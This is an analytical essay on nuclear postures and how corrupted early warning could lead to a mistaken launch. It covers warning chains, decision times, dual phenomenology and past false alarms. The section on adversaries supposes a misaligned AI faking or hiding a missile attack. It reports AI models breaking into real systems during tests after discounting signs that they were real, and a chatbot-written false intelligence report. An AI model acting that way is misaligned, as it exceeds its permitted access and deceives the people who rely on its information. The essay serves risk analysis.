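# Nuclear Postures That Resist Corrupted Warning: From Dual Phenomenology to De-alerting

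## How does a nuclear-armed state learn that it is under attack?

A nuclear posture is the combination of weapons, readiness and standing plans that determines when a state could fire its nuclear weapons, and on what evidence. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Some postures let a leader retaliate while enemy missiles are still in flight, when sensor reports are the only evidence of an attack. Under others, the leader waits until warheads have exploded. The choice matters most when the reports are wrong. This problem is called corrupted warning, which covers warning information that is false, altered or missing, whether the cause is a fault, a human adversary or an AI system.

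Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, connects the sensors to the leader and the leader to the weapons. In the United States, the authority belongs to the president, who exercises it through the equipment, procedures and people that make up NC3 (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). American NC3 is more a patchwork than a single system. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 separate components on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which also serve conventional forces.

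### From rocket plume to launch order

The American warning chain is the best documented, partly because Congress ordered a study that covers it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the chain from the first sensor to the final order.

Infrared satellites provide the first warning by detecting the hot plume from a ballistic missile's engines, which burn only for the first few minutes of flight. This shows that something has lifted off, and from where. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain pick the missile up later, once it has climbed above their horizon, and their tracks show where it is heading.

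At a warning centre, software matches satellite detections to radar tracks and raises an alert when the signals cross preset thresholds, as Saltini and colleagues describe. Human analysts still interpret the result today, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). They consider the international situation, since an alarm is more believable in a crisis than on a quiet day. They also need confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

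Officers and advisers then confer over dedicated links, usually before anyone brings in the president. Some of these calls end there because the alarm turns out to be false. If the threat looks real, the president joins a conference with the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), these advisers present an assessment of the attack, and the commander of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation.

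Chambers and colleagues found that in 2019 the president would probably have received the briefing by voice or video call, without the visual aids that hurricane forecasters provide, although work on a display tool had begun. Most of the senior officials on the call would have had little practice. Experts disagree about how strongly the procedure pushes toward launching. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Taking Nuclear Weapons Off High-Alert* (2016) that scripted and much-rehearsed steps bias it toward launching. Chambers and colleagues describe a looser process in which launching is possible but never the default, and they report that the scripts have become more conversational. They drew on official documents, table-top exercises and interviews with 33 experts, which are good evidence of how the procedure should run but weaker evidence of how a president woken at night would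 experience it.

The president alone decides whether to launch. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* points out that nobody can countermand the order later if the alarm proves false. The order is an encrypted message that launch crews authenticate before acting on it.

Russia's chain has similar parts but divides the work differently. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes algorithms that set the threat level automatically from satellite and radar data. The designers planned a visual channel so that operators could judge the picture for themselves, but later eliminated it. They reasoned that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. Operators can still argue, separately, that a warning is an error. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each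 have a briefcase terminal, and permission to launch requires codes from at least two of the three.

### Where the half hour goes

An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive. Official accounts leave out the detailed timings, but a few published figures put bounds on them.

According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military, a Chinese satellite takes about 90 seconds to detect a launch, and an alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre. American satellites are presumably no slower. A 1975 RAND report on Minuteman, the American silo missile, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until the missiles reach high altitude at about seven minutes. Subtracting four and seven minutes from thirty leaves nineteen for radar confirmation, analysis, the conference,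 finding the president, the briefing and the decision.

Estimates of how much of those nineteen minutes the president would have to decide vary widely. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer who became a disarmament scholar, put it at ten minutes at most (The Japan Times, 2017), which would leave at least nine for the steps before the decision. Lewis puts it at two to three minutes at best, which would leave sixteen or seventeen. Neither estimate is official, and the actual time would depend on the hour and the president's location.

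A missile launched from a submarine can arrive sooner, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's film guide *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* notes. How much sooner depends on where the submarine is. If a missile fired from close in takes fifteen minutes, the four minutes at the start and the seven at the end do not shrink, which leaves four for all the steps in between. Even Blair's estimate implies that the preliminaries alone need nine.

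| Step | Intercontinental missile (30 minutes) | Close-in submarine missile (15 minutes, assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection, alert to a command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirmation, analysis, conference, briefing | 9 to 17 | 4 at most, with nothing left to decide in |
| Decision | 10 (Blair) down to 2 (Lewis) | 0, unless staff skip steps |
| Order, launch and climb to high altitude | 7 | 7 |

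On these figures, any missile that lands in under twenty minutes leaves no time for a decision by the normal route. The calculation is rough, since it mixes a recent Chinese figure with an American one from 1975, but even if either were off by two or three minutes, a missile launched from a submarine would still leave no time for such a decision. Newer weapons may also reduce the time available to decide during an intercontinental attack. Chambers and colleagues warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles could escape timely detection, and that sensors able to track them were many years away.

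### Four postures

This time limit applies only to a state that wants to fire before the first impact. Under a *launch on warning* posture, a state retaliates after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. US officials usually call this option "launch under attack." A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, released by the National Security Archive, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The idea therefore arose at least partly from submarine attack, which leaves the least time to respond. The option entered American war plans during the Carter and Reagan administrations, and later administrations have kept it, with a stated policy of not relying on it.

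When warned of an attack, a state can also prepare its retaliation but hold it until instruments confirm nuclear explosions on its own territory, a posture called *launch after first detonations*. Perimeter, a backup command system that the Soviet Union introduced in 1986 and Russia still operates, works on a related principle, though accounts of it conflict. Ryabikhin repeats unconfirmed reports from anonymous sources that artificial intelligence software is at its centre. A reader's comment beneath the essay quotes a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel on the Soviet General Staff who helped design the country's nuclear command system. Yarynich writes that a human crew in a hardened bunker sends the order, and only if leaders have given preliminary authorisation, the crew has lost all contact with them, and different types of sensors, such as visual and seismic, report detonations. Yarynich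 was much closer to the system than the anonymous sources were, but a 2003 book cannot establish how Perimeter works now.

*Ride-out* means absorbing the attack and deciding on retaliation afterwards. The leader then has hours or days to decide instead of minutes, and can see what the warheads actually hit. But the state needs a survivable second-strike force, meaning weapons, commanders and communications that can still function after the attack. According to Chambers and colleagues, the more of this force would survive, the less a president loses by waiting.

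*De-alerting* is any physical or procedural change that lengthens the time needed to launch nuclear weapons, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. It affects the weapons more than the decision to launch them, so a de-alerted state cannot launch within minutes, whatever its sensors indicate. States can de-alert to different degrees. China stores most of its warheads separately, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it also rotates missile battalions from standby to ready-to-launch status.

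### Silos, trucks and submarines

How much pressure a leader feels to fire early depends heavily on where the weapons are. Chambers and colleagues identify three conditions that create the pressure: the state has warning that some of its weapons are in danger, it cannot move them to safety, and it can still fire them before they are destroyed. A missile in a silo meets all three. The enemy knows its fixed location, and once an accurate warhead is on its way, the only way to avoid losing the missile is to launch it, which its crew can do in minutes.

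A submarine on patrol normally does not meet the first condition, because the enemy cannot find it. If a threat does appear, the crew can take evasive action. Its missiles will still be usable the next day, so an alarm gives nobody a reason to fire them immediately. Bombers are vulnerable on a known airfield, but with enough warning their crews can fly them elsewhere. Missiles on trucks fall somewhere between those in silos and those on submarines. They are exposed in garrison but hard to target once dispersed, so a state can respond to early warning by dispersing them instead of launching them.

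The pressure to launch silo missiles quickly is strong only when the attack looks large enough to destroy most of them. An attack on a handful would leave the United States with hundreds more, plus its submarines, and little reason to hurry. But a president may feel the same urgency even with every missile safely at sea if he or she expects the attack to cut communications with the forces or kill the people entitled to give the order. Chambers and colleagues call an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time.

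### Who holds which posture

Outsiders infer postures from hardware, exercises and official statements, and they are much more confident about the United States than about other countries. The United States openly keeps the option to launch under attack, though it began a nuclear strategy review in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). Russia has the other full-scale warning system and, with the United States, nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count on high alert, so it is able to launch on warning. Britain and France keep fewer warheads on alert and have no silo missiles to lose, so they probably plan to ride out an attack before retaliating. China's posture is disputed. The Pentagon believes China is working toward an "early warning counterstrike" (essentially launch on warning) and has loaded more than 100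 silos. Gebara (2026), in written testimony to a House committee, treated the shift as established policy. The Arms Control Association, in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, judges that China's white paper falls short of confirming the claim, and the Center for Global Security Research, in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), cautions that the worst-case predictions are not necessarily the most likely. India and Pakistan appear to store their warheads separately from their missiles, except for a few that one Indian submarine may occasionally carry, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). It also lists no deployed warheads for Israel or North Korea, though on weaker evidence. Even the Russian and American counts became less certain in February 2026, when the New START treaty expired and its declarations no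 longer provided data.

Launch on warning plainly depends on warning data being true. If corrupted data show an attack where there is none (a false attack), the state could start a nuclear war. If they show nothing while real missiles are on their way (a hidden attack), the state would lose its silos. The other postures are harder to judge. A state that waits for detonations still relies on instruments to detect them, and one that rides out an attack still has to establish who carried it out. A state that keeps its warheads in storage may start moving them to its missiles because of an alarm.

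## How could an adversary, human or AI, corrupt that warning?

Warning information passes through sensors, communication links, software and several groups of people between the detection of a rocket plume and a president's decision, and any of them can introduce an error. The point where corruption enters largely determines how many data streams (sources of information, each with its own path to the decision-maker) go wrong together. What people might do next depends on what the corruption leads them to believe.

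### Where corruption can enter

The most obvious target is the sensor. An adversary might fool a satellite or radar into reporting something that is not there, or blind it so that it reports nothing. Either attack would corrupt a single data stream, and the others could still contradict it. An intruder on the link between a sensor and the warning centre could alter or delay the data even if the sensor works perfectly. Cutting the link is cruder, and operators would probably notice that the data had stopped.

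Corrupted processing software at the warning centre can affect several data streams at once. An error in the step that matches satellite and radar data could produce a false result from accurate inputs. A machine-learning system that combines sensor data into one assessment would operate at the same stage.

A mistake in the advisers' summary can mislead the president even when every sensor is right. In principle, such a mistake is easier to catch than a faulty sensor reading, because accurate data still exist earlier in the chain and an officer with time could check the summary against them.

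Intelligence reports come from outside the warning chain, but they affect how readily analysts believe an alarm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain pattern of sensor signals is a thousand times more likely during a real attack than during an ordinary hour. On a quiet day, analysts might put the chance of an attack in any given hour at one in a million. The alarm would raise that to about one in a thousand, and they would be right to suspect a fault. If forged intelligence had already persuaded them that the chance was one in a thousand, the same alarm would raise it to about one in two. An adversary who can plant convincing reports therefore may not need to tamper with a sensor, but would have to wait for an ordinary fault to set off the alarm.

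### What people would wrongly believe

The table sorts corruptions by the false belief they create. The entry points are inferences from how the chain works and include only the most direct routes.

| Corruption | False belief | Most direct ways in | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attack | Missiles are coming, when none are | Sensor, software, summary | Launch against a state that has not attacked |
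| Hidden attack | Nothing is happening, while missiles are in flight | Sensor, link, software | Loss of silos, bombers or leaders |
| False enemy readiness | The other side is preparing to strike, or standing down, when it is not | Intelligence reports, summary | A rush to higher alert, or misplaced calm |
| False own-force status | One's own weapons or communications are lost when they are sound, or the reverse | Link, software, summary | Pressure to fire early, or reliance on forces that cannot respond |
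| Forged or blocked order | Launch crews believe the president has ordered a launch, or has not | Link | Unauthorised launch, or no retaliation |
| False culprit | The wrong state carried out a real attack | Intelligence reports, sensor | Retaliation against a bystander |

A false picture of enemy readiness could start a re-alerting race, in which each side hurries to restore its launch readiness because it fears that the other is doing so. The false picture doesn't start a war directly, but once the race is under way, some of the alarming reports become true.

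Unlike the rest, forged and blocked orders deceive the crews, not the leader. Blocking an order is probably easier than forging one, because forging requires valid codes, while blocking requires disrupting the order's transmission on every available path.

A false culprit is most plausible when the missile comes from the sea. Whereas a launch point on land usually reveals who owns the missile, one in open ocean doesn't, so leaders would have to rely on intelligence about whose submarines were nearby.

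### Faults, hostile states and misaligned AI

Accidental faults are not timed to a crisis or tailored to what leaders are readiest to believe, and two unrelated faults seldom coincide. Once engineers find the cause of a fault, they can repair it, and the fault will not adapt to the repair.

A human adversary can choose the worst moment, study the safeguards and make several data streams agree. But he usually wants to survive, which rules out many options. A state that faked evidence that it had launched missiles at the United States would invite a nuclear strike on its own territory. If it planned a real first strike, it would gain far more from hiding the attack or blocking the order to respond, because either would make retaliation less likely. The main exception is an outsider, perhaps a third state or a terrorist group, that hopes to set two nuclear powers against each other. It would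 want to fake an attack or make the wrong country appear responsible for one, and would mainly need to avoid discovery.

Human adversaries may also corrupt warning without meaning to. Spies who enter a warning network only to read it could damage it. Defenders who discover the spies cannot easily tell whether they were collecting information or preparing to blind the network before an attack.

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could differ from a hostile state in three ways. Copies of one model could work on many systems at once, while a human team would have to choose among them. The model might already be part of the software that analysts and officers use, in which case it would not need to break in. It would have no territory or population to lose, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. If so, faking an attack, which is close to suicidal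 for most states, becomes a serious possibility.

That last step is conjecture, and there is a decent argument against it. AI systems depend on chips, electricity and data centres that people build and maintain, and a nuclear war would wreck much of that infrastructure. A system with long-range plans would therefore have reason to avoid nuclear war, at least until it could manage without people. There is no public evidence that any AI system has sought a nuclear war or tampered with a warning network.

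In a September 2026 account of four incidents, the AI company Anthropic described how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed break-ins too. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have fired it, and is sceptical of observers who detect bad intentions in the software.

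A model that mistakes a real network for a practice one could falsify real data without aiming to start a war, so the dispute over intentions matters less for corrupted warning. The bigger gap is that the evidence doesn't show a model could get into a nuclear warning system, which is far harder to reach than companies' networks.

A government could also use AI tools against another state's warning system. This would combine the breadth of AI with human planning, and the government would still fear retaliation. In the near term, this seems more likely than an AI acting on its own, because the necessary motives and tools already exist.

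### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship based on a false intelligence report that a chatbot had helped write. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

An analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had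 produced it.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is less certain, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. The Pentagon did not comment. Lillis and Cohen could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

This was a fault, since no adversary was involved. It entered through an intelligence report, and the second use of AI probably made it worse by making a chatbot's guess look like any other finished report. The chatbot had also drawn on both public and secret information, which a reader might have taken for independent confirmation. People were present at every stage, and Biddle points out that the model misled the military under direct human supervision.

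The military escaped because officials checked again while they could still call off the operation. During a missile alarm, they would have minutes at most to do so. The case is otherwise weak evidence about missile warning, because no satellite or radar was wrong, nobody considered using a nuclear weapon, and a false report about cargo is much easier to produce than false evidence of a missile attack.

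It may be better evidence about the intelligence that surrounds an alarm. One of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated. Officials said different parts of the government used different tools, with no common standard for verifying the results, and several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level.

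### How hard would the nuclear systems be to corrupt?

Published assessments treat the cyber risk to NC3 as real but give little detail. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), for example, lists three dangers of military AI: less confidence in second-strike forces, cyber weaknesses in command and control, and more false alarms in early warning. This is a general warning, not a finding about any particular system.

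The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017, often with fairly simple tools. One team could see what operators saw on their screens and manipulate the system. Comparable results for the nuclear warning chain are not public. But most of the chain's US components also serve conventional forces, so it is unlikely to be completely separate from the systems where testers found these problems.

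Sceptics have several good replies. Much of NC3 uses dedicated, encrypted links with no connection to the internet. Some of the equipment is so old that few attackers know it. Until 2019, for example, part of the American nuclear messaging system relied on eight-inch floppy disks. An intruder would also have to learn a secret and varied system without a copy to practise on, and one visible mistake could alert the defenders. Faking an attack convincingly would be especially hard, because the satellite and radar data would have to agree on time, place and trajectory.

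Isolation has failed before. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reached control equipment at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It replayed recordings of normal readings to the operators while it damaged the centrifuges, much as an adversary might hide an attack from a warning system. But Stuxnet also gives the sceptics some support, since it apparently took skilled government teams years to prepare. Old hardware gives only temporary protection, because the United States is replacing much of it with modern digital equipment. Secrecy will probably protect warning systems for longer, because a capable AI might analyse an unfamiliar system faster than people could but would still need to obtain information about it.

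AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses a different kind of scepticism. It notes that there are no data from nuclear wars on which to train an AI, that laws and agreements prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, and that using nuclear weapons will always be a matter of politics and war. These are sensible reasons to doubt that governments will let a machine make the launch decision, but they have much less bearing on whether a machine could mislead the person who makes it.

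How soon AI reaches the warning chain also matters. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that they absorb it slowly. This may well be true of warning centres, where a software change affects the decision whether to launch nuclear weapons. But the analyst with the chatbot showed that it is not true of all intelligence work.

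The sceptics are therefore most persuasive about sensors and launch orders, where an attacker would have to overcome isolation, encryption and secrecy, and least persuasive about intelligence reports and summaries. Analysts already use AI to write these, and a false statement in one can pass through the proper channels without a break-in.

### What promises of human control leave open

Governments have focused on a different danger, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers notes.

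Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted their understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It appears to cover military decisions in general, which would make it broader than the 2024 statement. But the public account comes from Bessent, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

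None of this amounts to a treaty. According to Perry World House, governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own, but they have not formally committed to renouncing it. The wider diplomatic setting is poor. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even after its chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House still thinks AI may be one of the more promising subjects for nuclear agreements, because worry about it has created momentum that traditional arms control lacks.

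A binding pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not solve the problem of corrupted warning, even if every government honoured it, because it would not affect what the decision-maker knows. A president who hears that hundreds of missiles are on their way, consults advisers and orders a launch in good faith has kept the pledge, whether or not the missiles exist. Shanahan makes the related complaint that the consensus on human control draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI spread through NC3 may give leaders false confidence in their information. He wants governments to examine the conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence systems around NC3 as well as its well-documented core.

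Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that a warning can mislead even when its information is true. In a hypothetical exercise they present, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees the movement as possible preparation for something worse. That conclusion may be wrong even though a human is in charge.

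They also cite a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate.

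Every casualty figure in the experiment was explicit, and nobody lied to the participants. Yet changing which options were presented together changed how many of them favoured a nuclear strike. An AI system that drafts a leader's options could have the same effect, by design or by accident, even if every fact in the draft were correct. The survey is weak evidence about decisions during a missile alarm, since its participants were members of the public with no warheads minutes away. It does support Slovic and Lin on the narrower point that accurate information alone cannot guarantee a sound decision.

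The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that would turn human control from a principle into operational safeguards. The association's earlier article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests a formal commitment to human control and automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Neither measure would stop a launch that a deceived president had personally ordered. The article also recommends moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would leave more time to discover the deception before anyone acted on it.

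## How does dual phenomenology work, and which errors does it catch?

Dual phenomenology, which in practice means confirmation by both infrared satellites and ground radar, is good at catching natural events that look like a missile to one kind of sensor. It is much weaker against mistakes that people and computers later make with the data. Such mistakes caused two of the best-known American false alarms.

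### First the heat, then the echo

Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calculated that a missile's plume gives off enough energy for a satellite to detect it without an especially sensitive sensor. Distinguishing the plume from the background is harder, because sunlight reflected off clouds is also bright. The Soviet Union avoided much of this problem by having its early satellites view American missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile stood out against cold space. Once the engines stop, typically at an altitude of 200 to 300 kilometres, there is little left for the satellite to detect.

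Radar bounces radio waves off the missile or its warheads, so it works whether or not the engines are burning. But it cannot see over the horizon. For a radar at ground level, the greatest distance *d* at which an object at height *h* is visible is

*d* = √((*R* + *h*)² − *R*²),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,378 kilometres. An object 200 kilometres up comes into view at about 1,600 kilometres, and one 1,000 kilometres up at about 3,700. A missile launched 5,000 kilometres away is therefore still out of sight when its engines stop, and the radar picks it up only as it climbs higher and comes closer. This is why the United States built radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska. Podvig estimated that they give up to 20 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, compared with about 10 for radars farther south on American territory.

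The two sensors thus detect the same missile at different times and by different means. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a plume to a satellite, but a radar will find nothing there to track. Orbiting debris returns a radar echo, but no satellite will have detected a launch beforehand. A natural event would have to glow like a rocket engine and then, minutes later, return an echo from the path of a missile launched from that spot to fool both sensors.

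Satellites and radars can both correctly detect a harmless rocket, and people can still mistake it for an attack. RAND analysts warn that the spread of ballistic missiles around the world, or American intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, could cause both types of sensor to show genuine-looking signs of an attack.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree also makes a real attack harder to confirm. As an invented example, suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a missile that is not there and a 1 in 100 chance of missing one that is. If the errors are independent, the chance that both report a false attack is 1 in a million. But the chance that at least one misses a real attack is about 2 in 100, twice that of a single sensor.

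### What the wait for radar costs

Marsh's 1985 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, estimates how long each step takes. The first satellite report arrives within about two minutes of launch, and the system takes another 30 seconds to judge whether the report shows a threat. Radar confirms the threat three to seven minutes after that. Two-sensor confirmation therefore comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, or later if the missile flies low enough to stay below the radar's horizon.

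An intercontinental attack leaves time to wait for radar confirmation. Marsh calculated that if the missiles took thirty minutes to arrive, the president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide. That is far more than Blair's ten minutes or Lewis's two to three, largely because Marsh allowed only 30 seconds between radar confirmation and the start of the president's decision. Even if Marsh's estimate is much too high, waiting for radar takes up only a small part of the half hour.

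If a nearby submarine launched a missile with a flight time of twelve minutes, Marsh's figures would leave the president three minutes to decide at best and none at worst. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, could report a threat that only one kind of sensor had detected, but would call the assessment "low confidence". "High confidence" required both kinds. The rule does not stop a president from acting on a low-confidence assessment. Marsh expected any president with peaceful intentions to wait for the second sensor, but recognised that time pressure might force a decision without it.

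### The American procedure on paper

A partly redacted US military manual, Strategic Command Instruction 534-16, describes how the warning system is meant to handle these reports. Strategic Command issued it in 2011 and released it in 2018 after a freedom of information request from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, cautions that a newer document may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed, but argues that the basic design still applies.

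The instruction divides warning into three tasks. *Detection* means distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. *Discrimination* means using the launch point and direction to judge whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. *Notification* means sending the result to command centres by computer or voice. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the instruction's repeated demand for "unambiguous" warning. His concern is reasonable, because a leader who has been promised unambiguous information may be slower to question it.

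Commanders also need to know when one kind of sensor is unavailable. The instruction rates each system's coverage of a threat area as red below 25 per cent, yellow from 25 to just under 75 per cent, and green at 75 per cent or more. The ratings for infrared and radar together show where the system can provide dual phenomenology. A green rating can still leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered, and a second kind of sensor might never confirm a missile from that part.

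Some of the other checks belong to theatre warning, which alerts forces in regions such as Europe or Korea to shorter-range missiles. Under the instruction, a region gets a green rating for coverage by the older infrared satellites only if two of them can see all of it. Views from two angles help operators locate a missile in three dimensions and should expose a reflection that is visible from only one direction. But both satellites detect heat, so this is not dual phenomenology, and a fault in the software that interprets heat signals could affect both.

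Theatre operators must also take two separate actions to send a missile warning message in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. The same person can do both, so the procedure prevents accidental sends but does little to stop an operator who believes a false report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. Doing so saves very little time per message and removes the check when a mistaken message could do the most damage.

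Theatre missiles arrive so quickly that commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. That makes sense for troops who need to take shelter, since a false alarm does them little harm. Strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear launch, has to meet a much stricter standard.

The two systems are formally separate, but they share satellites and a ground control station. Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread through a centralised warning system in seconds or minutes, whereas the loosely connected regional commands of the 1980s would have dampened it. The instruction does not show that this has happened, but it lists possible operator errors, including reporting a missile that never existed, labelling a theatre missile as the wrong type, and giving one missile two track numbers. A second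 sensor can also add errors as well as remove them. Marsh described a similar problem in the strategic system, where the display might show two missiles if satellites and radars placed one launch at slightly different points. With debris about, four or five missiles could look like thirty.

### How often officers used the filter

NORAD's own figures, which Marsh obtained and Hayes reproduces, show how many suspicious events the system had to deal with.

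| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, and only six led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When Marsh wrote, nobody had called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which involves the president. By 1983 officers were evaluating a possible threat about five times a week. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase does not show that the system was becoming less reliable.

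These figures measure the whole screening process, not just the second sensor. For example, an officer might rule out an attack by recognising a solar reflection, or by telephoning a radar site and learning that its screens were empty. No comparable figures are public for today's system, which has more to sort through. According to Hayes, an uneventful shift at the main American satellite warning base involves six to 20 missiles, while combatants in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

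Marsh also used the figures to estimate how much protection a second sensor provides. The thesis counts the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms arriving at random, about one a year. If a president were willing to launch on the evidence of a single kind of sensor, the first opportunity for an accidental war would therefore come after about a year. If the president insisted on two, a second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first, which leaves three minutes of a thirty-minute flight for launching. For one false alarm a year, the probability is

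*P* = 1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 0.00005,

because a year has 525,600 minutes. The average wait would be about 19,500 years. Marsh considered even this too short, since the two alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and agree on where the missiles started and where they would land.

The calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If one false alarm in a thousand affected both kinds of sensor, the average wait would fall to 1,000 years. An adversary who deliberately falsified both would make the calculation meaningless. Some of the alarms in Marsh's count came from computers and communications equipment, not sensors, and one fault in that equipment can produce a complete picture of an attack.

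### Four false alarms

The 1979 alarm is the clearest example. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated all the signals of a massive Soviet first strike into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre in Colorado. In June 1980, a failed chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false missile counts into messages to other command posts. Marsh reports that when officers checked with the sensor sites, the displays there showed no sign of a launch.

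In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the two most famous cases from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents are available.

| What was corrupted | What exposed the error | Did a second kind of sensor do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, United States: a warning computer showed a training tape as a real attack | Raw satellite data showed no launches | No. Officers went back to the original sensors |
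| 1980, United States: a failed chip put false missile counts into messages | Sensor sites had no launches on their displays | No. Officers went back to the original sensors |
| 1983, Soviet Union: software misread satellite signals in difficult light | The duty officer saw no missiles in the satellite's visual picture and doubted that an attack would be so small | No. He relied on the same satellite system and his own judgement |
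| 1995, Russia: radar correctly detected a Norwegian research rocket, but its operators probably had not received Norway's advance notice | The military identified the rocket as harmless | Apparently not, though Russia has never disclosed the details |

None of these cases is known for radar overruling a satellite, or the reverse, partly because alarms resolved that way rarely become famous. If a satellite reports a strange flash and radar detects nothing, a few duty officers usually settle the matter and it gets little publicity. The four cases are therefore a poor measure of how often dual phenomenology works, but better evidence of what it misses.

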